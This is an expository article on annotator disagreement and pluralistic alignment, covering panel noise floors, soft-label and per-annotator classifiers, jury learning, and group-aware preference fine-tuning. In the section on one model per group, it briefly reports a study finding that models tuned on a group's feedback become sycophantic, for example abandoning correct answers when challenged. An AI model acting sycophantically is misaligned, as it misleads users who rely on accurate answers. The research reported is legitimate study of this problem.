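The table above assumes we know the true share, which we don't with real data. But we can estimate how noisy a panel is by randomly splitting each text's raters into two halves and measuring how much the halves differ. Averaging over many random splits gives a stable estimate.

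If 100 raters split evenly on a text, two random halves of 50 will differ by about 0.08 on average, while a perfect model would differ from the full panel by about 0.04. The difference between the halves is twice as large because both are noisy and each has half the raters. So a model 0.08 from the full panel predicts it as well as one half predicts the other, but could still improve.

The same idea works for correlations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people understand abstract words, defines the human ceiling as the correlation between two independent panels of the same size. Researchers with only one panel can correlate its two halves and apply the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), to correct for the halves' smaller size. If the halves correlate at 0.6, two full panels would be expected to correlate at 0.75.

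This figure is the expected correlation between two noisy panels. *The Grounding Gap* describes it as the highest correlation that a noiseless model could be expected to reach, but that ceiling is too low because a perfect model would add no sampling noise of its own. Under the usual assumptions, such a model would reach the square root of the figure, or about 0.87 here. Inoshita likewise cites simulations showing that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on a model's performance. A model can therefore score above the panel-to-panel correlation without understanding people better than they understand one another.

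Half-panels also prevent a circular test. If the same labels set the ceiling and score the model, the ceiling fits the noise in those labels, so Inoshita estimates the ceiling from one half and scores the model on the other. This works poorly with few raters. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, each comment has an average of 3.41 raters. Estimates of the share of a classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical estimator. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible.

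### More texts or more raters?

With 1,000 labels, a study could have one rater label each of 1,000 forum comments, or 50 raters label each of 20. The first plan is better for estimating how often people find the forum's comments offensive overall, because the result depends less on which comments happened to be chosen. For checking a model's estimate for each comment, one rater per comment is useless, while 50 lower the error floor to 0.06.

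Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this trade-off using distributions fitted to real datasets. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and the other from a version mixed with noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest budget that could reliably tell the better model from the worse one (p ≤ 0.05). These are the results when the worse model's distribution was 30% noise:

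| Dataset | Scored by agreement with the majority | Scored by total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per text | 1,000 labels, 120 per text |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 labels, 1 per text | 500 labels, 80 per text |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 labels, 2 per text | 1,000 labels, 140 per text |

Total variation distance compares whole distributions, so it benefits from more raters per text, while agreement with the majority benefits from more texts. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per text are often too few, and that around 1,000 labels can be enough if the balance between texts and raters suits the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached a similar result on seven datasets, where as many as 100 responses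 per text sometimes gave more reproducible results than fewer.

A developer shouldn't copy the table directly, because a thousand labels at 120 per text covers only eight texts. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model is wrong in the same general way everywhere, but a real model might do well on eight comments about politics and badly on comments about religion. The simulation also drew as many answers from each model as from the human panel, so adding raters reduced the noise in the models' answers as well as the panel's. Adding raters may help less with a model that states a percentage. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for total variation on these three datasets was only five to seven. They haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

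*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) is compatible with them, although it reports that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on half as many. Ranking systems on overall quality is closer to the forum-wide average than to a text-by-text comparison. The study also had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test large panels.

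The number of labels also overstates how much information they contain when the same people supply many of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's own variability and finds that p-values rise, so researchers need larger budgets. This analysis requires an ID for each rater that stays the same across texts, which many public datasets leave out.

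### What DICES, POPQUORN and PRISM can support

| Dataset | People | Material | Ratings of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US (104 after quality checks) | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 (104 after checks) |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 in the US | 1,500 Reddit comments | 8.7 on average |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 506 in the US | 3,718 emails | 6.7 on average |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 LLMs | Usually 1 |

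DICES-350 is the best of the three for checking a model's distribution text by text. Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to the groups seeing different texts. But there were only 104 raters. If the Black raters happen to be unusually strict, adding conversations won't correct that, because the same people rate every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues also aimed for groups of equal size, so the overall average needs weights to estimate American opinion. The conversations are also atypical, because people wrote them to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies.

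The panel's majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations, so a model that always matched the majority would disagree with the expert just as often. In most of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

POPQUORN's 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people cover four tasks, two of which are reading comprehension and rewriting emails. For the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) asked people to rate comments from 1 to 5. With about nine raters per comment, the floor for an evenly split yes/no question would be 0.14, which is too high for judging most individual estimates. The dataset is much better for measuring average differences between groups across many texts. Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, and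 that people aged 60–64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did.

They found no significant difference between men and women. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, took 1,000 ratings from the same task and found that men gave higher ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58). The first result is probably more reliable because it is based on far more ratings and controls for which comments people saw.

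The participants matched the US population on sex, age and race, but not necessarily on education. That matters for the politeness task, where people with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school degree did. A panel with too many graduates would underestimate how polite the population finds the emails.

PRISM can't provide a noise floor for individual texts, because participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies they received. It is more useful for studying what different people ask chatbots and which models they prefer, but Kirk and colleagues found that even model rankings were noisy with samples of 100 people. They also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US data, a sample of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the whole population than a representative sample of 100 did,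 but worse for people who weren't white. PRISM's full sample covers many countries but is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

### How small groups run out of raters

Dividing a panel by several traits at once leaves few raters in each group. Aroyo and colleagues planned ten people for each of 12 combinations of age and race. The final panel had three age groups and five racial groups, or about seven people per combination, which gives a floor of 0.16 on an evenly split text. Dividing by gender as well leaves three or four people per combination, so the floor is close to that for three raters, even though the dataset has over 100 ratings per text.

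POPQUORN has fewer ratings from small groups. A group that makes up 13% of its offensiveness panel supplies about one rating per comment. A group that makes up 2% has about five people and supplies one rating for every six comments. When Mehrotra and colleagues drew a small number of politeness ratings at random, an average of only 9.2 came from people aged 50 and over, who are not a small group. Sampling more heavily from such groups can help if raters from them are available.

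The direct solution is to recruit a full panel from each group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant gender group, and recruited 97 non-binary participants to extend the dataset. Fifty ratings on each of 120 comments is 6,000 ratings for one group, and collecting that many from each of three age bands within the group would bring the total to 18,000. Amin and colleagues point out that recruiting enough people from some small or intersectional groups is impossible whatever the budget.

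## Training classifiers on every annotator's label

A developer who has ten labels for each text still has to decide what a model should learn from them. Most experiments use BERT or RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are much smaller than current models and take little compute to fine-tune for classifying text. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, called a head, turns those numbers into a probability for each category. The methods differ mainly in what the head predicts.

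### From majority vote to soft loss

In the standard baseline, the developer keeps only the majority label for each text and trains the model to give that label a high probability, p. The penalty for each text, called the loss, is −log p, which is lowest when p is 1. For the comment that six of ten annotators found offensive, training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that it is offensive, although four annotators didn't find it so.

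A soft loss uses the whole soft label:

−Σᵢ Σ_c p_hum(c | xᵢ) log p_θ(c | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, c is a category, p_hum is the share of annotators who chose c, and p_θ is the model's probability for c. For the same comment, the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 at that minimum and 1.85 when p is 0.99.

Showing the model the comment ten times, six times as "offensive" and four times as "not offensive", and averaging the losses would give the same result, so the soft loss is ordinary training without the majority vote. A model that has learned the 60/40 split perfectly will still answer "offensive" if it has to pick one category, so a website that deletes everything above 50% would delete the comment whether the model was trained on soft labels or the majority vote. Soft labels make a difference if somebody uses the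 probability, for example by sending close cases to a moderator, or if the extra information makes the model better overall.

This works as described only if the soft label is the vote share. *Perspectives in Play*, by Muscato and colleagues, instead passes the votes through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each vote count and divides each result by their sum. With two votes against one, the larger category gets e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the smaller gets 0.27.

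| Votes | Vote share of the majority | Softmax over the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 12 to 6 | 0.67 | 0.998 |

The softmax depends only on the difference between vote counts, so it treats votes of two to one and twelve to six very differently, even though the proportions are the same. The distortion is modest in the datasets used, most of which have about three annotators per text. If eighteen annotators split twelve to six, the minority label would get almost no probability.

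### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* tested three ways to train classifiers on labels linked to individual annotators, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post.

The first design, an ensemble, trains eighteen separate models, one on each annotator's labels. The multi-label design trains one model with eighteen outputs. The multi-task design also trains one model, but gives each annotator a separate head. If an annotator hasn't labelled a post, the loss for that post leaves out their output. A vote across all eighteen outputs determines the label of a new post.

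| Design | F1 for hate, against the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote baseline | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The ensemble probably did worst because each of its models was trained only on the posts that one person had labelled. The multi-task model gained about two points by wrongly flagging fewer posts. Of the posts it flagged, 59% were hateful according to the majority, compared with 50% for the baseline. But it also found fewer of the hateful posts (60% against 69%), so which classifier is more responsible depends on whether false alarms or missed hateful posts do more harm.

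The gain was less consistent on GoEmotions, which had 82 annotators. The multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, it beat the baseline on four, though the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped. Some annotators had never used a particular label in the training data, so their classification heads had no positive examples of it to learn from.

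Separate outputs were more clearly useful for measuring uncertainty. On the Gab posts, the variance among the eighteen predictions tracked annotators' actual disagreement more closely than standard confidence measures did. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it didn't, out of a maximum of 0.25. However, a plain model trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well. A moderator may therefore not need eighteen outputs to predict whether people will disagree about a post, though they help identify which people will.

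As a compromise between majority voting and training one model per annotator, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. It reports that this classifies better than either alternative and takes fewer resources than one model per annotator. Pooling labels within a group gives each output more training examples, but an annotator who agrees with nobody may still be put in a group.

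### Annotator embeddings

Training a separate head for each person becomes impractical when a thousand people have labelled forty texts each. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models that scale better because they represent every annotator as a point in one shared space. The model learns the coordinates of each point, called an embedding, during training.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of embedding in *You Are What You Annotate*. Each person has an annotator embedding, which starts with no information about them. Each person also has an annotation embedding, which is the average of learned embeddings for the labels they gave to other texts, so someone who usually answers "very negative" gets a different one from someone who usually answers "neutral". The model calculates a weight for each embedding from the text and the embedding, then adds the weighted embedding to its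 representation of the text, so it can give different answers for different people. These additions increase the model's size by less than 1%.

These are the accuracies for BERT with the annotator embedding, when predicting each person's own label:

| Dataset | Known annotators: text only | With embedding | New annotators: text only | With embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
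| Emotion | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

The embedding helped on every dataset when the model had been trained on other labels from the same person, by as much as 13 points on sentiment. For people who were not in the training data, the model did slightly worse than one that ignored the annotator. Deng and colleagues call this loss minimal on most datasets, which is fair. But if a company trained such a model on its 800 annotators, it would predict those annotators' labels better without learning anything more about its users.

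### Jury learning

Once a model can predict each annotator's answer, a developer can choose whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for making this choice openly. The paper cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 after researchers properly accounted for labels from people outside the majority. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

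The developer first chooses how many jurors come from each group, for instance six women and six men. The system then draws matching annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would rate a new comment, using techniques from film recommendation software. It averages the jurors' predicted ratings, repeats the process many times with other annotators, and reports the median of the averages. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

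For the text that 70% of women and 30% of men find offensive, replacing that jury with nine women and three men has the same effect as counting each woman's answer three times. The jury's makeup can decide the outcome, as the choice of crowd workers does in ordinary training, but the developer has to write down the jury's makeup.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for toxic comments. The juries' share of non-white people was 2.9 times that in a large toxicity dataset, and their share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

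The 14% figure is good evidence that jury composition matters, but it can't show that the changed decisions were better, because that depends on whose judgment should prevail. Developers should also be cautious about the 31.5 ratio, because non-binary annotators must have been rare in the dataset for it to be that large. A jury with several non-binary seats could therefore depend on predictions about a handful of real people, even if the jury is drawn thousands of times.

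### A baseline that had collapsed

Muscato and colleagues report some of the most striking gains from soft labels. They fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on hate speech (GabHate, the same Gab posts as above), abusive messages to chatbots (ConvAbuse), irony (EPIC), and the stance of news articles on controversial topics. They scored the models on macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category, giving rare and common categories equal weight.

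| Task | Model | Majority vote | Ensemble | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GabHate | RoBERTa | 48.6 | 47.8 | 72.3 |
| GabHate | BERT | 47.8 | 47.8 | 71.0 |
| ConvAbuse | RoBERTa | 61.2 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| ConvAbuse | BERT | 45.1 | 45.1 | 57.7 |
| EPIC | RoBERTa | 66.8 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| EPIC | BERT | 56.8 | 48.0 | 61.0 |
| Stance | RoBERTa | 45.6 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| Stance | BERT | 39.2 | 43.3 | 45.2 |

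Soft labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons and added more than 23 points on GabHate. But a classifier that answers "not hate" to every post and is right 91.5% of the time would have an average F1 of 47.8 out of 100. Its F1 would be 95.6 for "not hate", with 91.5% precision and 100% recall, and 0 for "hate".

Three of the four GabHate baselines scored exactly what a constant answer of "not hate" would score, with an accuracy of 91.5%, and the fourth scored less than a point higher. They had learned to label practically everything "not hate". The same thing happened on ConvAbuse, where three of the four baselines scored 45.1, the same as a constant answer that is right 82.1% of the time.

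The gain on GabHate therefore shows that the soft-label models learned to detect some hate speech when the baselines had learned almost none. Soft labels may make this kind of failure less likely, since a post with one "hate" vote out of three still teaches the model something. But majority labels don't always lead to it, since the majority-vote baseline in *Dealing with Disagreements* worked normally on the same corpus. Its precision and recall imply a macro-F1 of roughly 76, higher than the soft-label models' scores, and the multi-task model's imply about 78. The two papers split the data differently and used different versions of BERT, so the comparison is rough. Still, this 2-point difference is a more believable estimate of what separate labels add to a working classifier than the 23-point gain on GabHate.

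On ConvAbuse, the only baseline that worked beat soft labels by 12 points. Muscato and colleagues suggest that annotators agreed too often there for the extra perspectives to help. That could be right, but the reported scores are also hard to reconcile. The soft-label RoBERTa model has a reported accuracy of 85.1% and a reported macro-F1 of 49.0. On a test set where 82.1% of messages are harmless, a classifier that accurate can't have a macro-F1 below about 60. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the models were evaluated on different test sets.

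Irony and stance are the fairer tests, and the results on them are encouraging but small. Soft labels improved scores by 1.9 to 4.2 points over the better of the two baselines, although RoBERTa's accuracy on irony fell from 79.1% to 74.4%. The stance accuracies are consistent with a test set of 139 articles, where one article changes accuracy by 0.7 points.

The paper's other main result is that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on every task, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions, 1 for ones with no overlap). On GabHate, the soft-label models scored 0.05, while the majority-vote baselines scored 0.39 (RoBERTa) and 0.69 (BERT).

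Those baseline figures don't fit classifiers that nearly always answer "not hate". Suppose such a classifier gives "not hate" a probability of 95%, about the average confidence of the baselines, and each post has three annotators. Using the softmax labels, its divergence is:

| Annotators' votes | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 3 to 0 for "not hate" | about 0 |
| 2 to 1 for "not hate" | 0.07 |
| 2 to 1 for "hate" | 0.40 |
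| 3 to 0 for "hate" | 0.72 |

Only 8.5% of the test posts had a majority for "hate". Even if all of them were unanimous and every other post split two to one, the average divergence would be 0.085 × 0.72 + 0.915 × 0.07, or about 0.13. A divergence of 0.69 would require the model to disagree with the annotators on most posts, which a model with 91.5% accuracy doesn't do. The irony baselines' divergences are too high for the same reason. The calculation or its description seems to be wrong.

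In the most favourable case, the constant classifier would have a divergence of about 0.03. A classifier could therefore reach the soft-label models' divergence of 0.05 without using the text of the posts, so that result is weak evidence that the models had learned which posts divide people.

### Predicting individuals

A shared task, in which teams compete on the same data, gives a broader comparison. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements competition, in which fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. One task was to predict the distribution of answers to each text, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

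Individuals' labels were hard to predict. A baseline that always gave the most common label came fifth of eleven overall, ahead of several purpose-built systems. On irony, where 506 people had labelled texts in nine languages, it mispredicted 31.6% of individual answers. The winning system mispredicted 28.9% and was the only one that did significantly better than the baseline.

The results were much better on paraphrase and inference. On inference, the best system reduced the error from 34.5% to 12.4%. But those two datasets had advantages that most applications will lack. The same four people had labelled every text, and they had also written explanations, which the leading systems used.

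The winning team first trained an LLM on more than 40 datasets in which annotators disagreed. To predict an annotator's label, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit. These examples produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team did find nationality and ethnicity helpful in a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. As Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition couldn't show how well any of these systems would predict labels from new annotators.

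Predicting a distribution doesn't always require information about the annotators. The three best teams overall predicted each person's answer and added up the answers, but a team that ignored annotators and trained directly on the distributions tied for first place on irony. The winning average distance on irony was 0.42, or 0.21 when halved to match the scale of the noise-floor tables. With five raters, even a perfect model would have an average distance of 0.19 on evenly split texts and less on the others, so part of the error is probably sampling noise that no training method could remove.

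In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined why demographic details sometimes seem to help. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small LLM from Meta, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They compared four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator; and the text with both the traits and the number.

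Traits improved the model's predictions for annotators it had seen in training, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding traits to the number brought no substantial gain. Neither helped with new annotators. The traits had mostly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was using them like an ID number. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can learn that annotator's habits from the description without learning anything about Hispanic women.

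This is compatible with the group differences in POPQUORN, which supplied two of the five tasks. An average gap like the 0.18 points between Black and Asian participants is too small to change most people's choice of a whole number from 1 to 5, so a real difference of this size can still be nearly useless for predicting an individual's answer.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that distinguishes annotators, who supply the training labels, from users, who appear only after training. With new users and new texts, a RoBERTa model given only the text had an F1 of 0.555 on irony, against 0.542 for one also given the user's traits. The corresponding scores were 0.567 and 0.558 for abusive language, and 0.688 and 0.691 for hate speech. DICES was the exception, with a larger gain from traits, from 0.340 to 0.400. Traits can therefore improve predictions for new users, but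 developers shouldn't assume that they do without testing them on people outside the training data.

### The people whom models predict worst

The main promise of these methods is that they protect minority views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well the methods predict the labels of people who hold such views. They used 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms, including versions of the multi-task model, methods borrowed from recommendation systems, and simple averages.

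For every annotator, the researchers calculated a disagreement score (the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently) and how many of the dataset's texts the annotator had left unlabelled. They then related both to the model's error for that annotator, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range, which makes errors comparable across scales of different lengths.

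| One standard deviation more of | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Unlabelled texts | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

When both the labels and the model's answers are yes or no, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same increase adds 0.4 to the squared error. If the typical error for an average annotator is one point, it would be about 1.2 points for someone one standard deviation more contrary. The gap is moderate for most people but grows with distance from the consensus. It persisted when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

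Training on dissenters' labels is therefore not enough to make a model predict them as accurately as other annotators' labels. Overall accuracy can be high despite this, because people near the consensus usually supply most of the test labels. A developer who claims to protect minority views should at least report the error separately for annotators who often disagree with the rest.

Majority voting would presumably predict dissenters' labels even less accurately than these methods do, and the result doesn't show otherwise. Someone with unusual but consistent views and someone who clicks at random both get a high disagreement score, so the result can't distinguish between them. No method could predict the random clicker's labels.

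The second row of the table is more surprising, since one would expect a model to predict people better when it has more of their labels. The difference was not significant (p = 0.16). One plausible explanation is that a model with little information about someone predicts something close to the average answer, which works well for anyone who is close to average. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that withholding data is unlikely to make a model much less accurate for the person who withholds it, but they note that the study is correlational. They didn't remove anyone's labels and retrain the models, so they can't say how accuracy would change for a dissenter who contributed fewer or more labels.

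They also suggest that dataset creators who want high performance could write guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably work, as it did for Röttger and colleagues. But the model would get fewer dissenters wrong only because the labels would no longer reflect what the annotators themselves think.

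## Fine-tuning chat models on feedback from different groups

A chat model usually has to give one reply, whereas a classifier can predict that opinion on a comment is split 60 to 40. Chat model developers therefore need a way to turn many people's preferences into a single way of answering. The standard method is preference fine-tuning, which trains the model on people's choices between responses.

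### From choices to a reward

The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, break into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then show people pairs of responses and train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

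Finally, they train the chat model to write responses with high scores. A penalty of strength β discourages it from drifting far from the original model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. In the ideal case it produces the same model as RLHF, so what follows applies to both.

Suppose again that six of ten annotators prefer a cautious refusal and four prefer a frank answer. The reward model fits the pooled share of 60% by scoring the refusal ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the frank answer. It would learn the same difference whether all ten people were nearly indifferent or two groups flatly disagreed. If the six belong to one group and the four to another, the model ranks the two responses as the larger group does, which is the wrong order for everyone in the smaller group.

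The last step then exaggerates the difference. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, the fine-tuned model's odds of refusing are 1.5 to the power of 1/β:

| β | Chance that the model refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A β of 0.1 is common for DPO. With that setting, if annotators split 60/40 in favor of refusing, the trained model almost always refuses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this kind of narrowing preference collapse, and notes that it can happen even when the reward supports a broader range of responses.

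A single reward can reflect a minority's preferences when the prompt shows who is asking. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn that children and doctors need different answers. When the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the reward follows the majority's preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect with two groups of users whose conflicting preferences GPT-4 simulated. They trained one reward model on each of several mixes and checked how often it predicted each group's choices:

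| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a two-to-one ratio was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority. Overall accuracy might not show this. If the test users were split ten to one, like the training users, overall accuracy would be about 69%, the same as for the balanced mix.

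Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the loss to a group has a lower bound, which rises as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But if two groups want incompatible replies to the same prompt, any single model will disappoint one of them, whatever reward it was trained on, and a developer can only change which group is disappointed and by how much.

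### Optimising for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF applies the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the chat model, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise that group's reward.

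In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test used three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences and a model with 7 billion parameters. These are the averages over the three pairs of how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's response to the original model's:

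| Training | Win rate, majority group | Win rate, minority group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin did best for both groups. But balancing the data gave the minority almost two-thirds of the improvement that MaxMin did, and it is much easier to do. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both the simulated users and the judge, so no people from minority groups evaluated whether the model had improved.

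*MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult, because the formula for predicting choices depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well and make the group look better off, so somebody has to choose a common scale. Somebody also has to decide which groups deserve the protection, as with giving extra weight to the people a text targets.

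### One model per group

A developer could instead give each group its own model. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) for 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They turned Pew survey questions into chat prompts and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, they marked the reply arguing for the group's most common answer as preferred. They then fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using equal amounts of data for the groups being compared.

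On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models gave a particular group's answer 29% of the time. After DPO on one group's feedback, a model gave that group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28%, so the effect of training was specific to the group but far from complete.

Fine-tuning moved models closer to every group, but by different amounts. Models started closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled because Democrats gained more. Models also started closer to men than to women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. Developers therefore can't assume that giving every group the same amount of data will benefit them all equally.

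Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models had become sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users, as a side effect. They scored the models on seven measures, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. None of the test prompts contained information about the user's group. The shifts differed between groups, and the same model often shifted in opposite directions on different measures. For example, a model could become less accommodating in style but more compliant in substance. Averaging the seven measures would have hidden most of this. These results are a good reason to test more than the opinions of a model trained on a group's feedback.

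Training a separate model for each group still leaves a majority vote within the group, because each model was trained to argue only for its group's most common answer, even if barely half the group held it. Modeling individuals would avoid this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes ways to do this that resemble annotator embeddings and can work with a handful of preferences from each person.

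### Rewards that split as people do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use several reward functions without assigning anyone to a group. They call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the 60/40 case, five equally weighted functions would be calibrated if three scored the refusal higher and two scored the frank answer higher. A single function has to score one response higher, so it would be off by at least 40 percentage points.

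Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but an approximately calibrated set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. Halving the typical error could therefore take about four times as many functions. Each function produces its own chat model, so the developer must store all the models and decide whether to show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. In experiments, the sets that Halpern and colleagues trained were better calibrated than the best possible single reward, which is fairly easy to beat on questions that divide people.

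The method needs no information about who the annotators are, which helps with privacy and lets it work on datasets that never recorded this information. But it can't recover which views real people hold together. Suppose annotators split evenly on a question about religion and on another about drugs. The same half may have preferred the cautious answer both times, or the two halves may have been largely different people. The percentages are the same in both cases, so a calibrated reward function might combine opinions that hardly anyone holds together. In the terms used earlier, the method aims for population match and doesn't guarantee group match.

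*SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses soft labels to train a single LLM. It rewards the model for matching the distribution of annotators' labels and gives disputed examples more influence. This method suits an LLM annotator better than a chat model.

### Principles written by the public

The public can also influence a model by writing its rules. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a model to follow a list of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on such principles. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Anthropic first announced the experiment in 2023.

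The researchers divided participants into two opinion groups by their votes, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement needed a product of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. A statement with 86% support in both groups would pass, at 0.74. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would fail, at 0.67, although its support among all participants would also be about 86%. The rule therefore gave the smaller group some protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone.

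Huang and colleagues then trained two models the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The difference was largest for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The two models scored nearly the same on mathematics and general knowledge.

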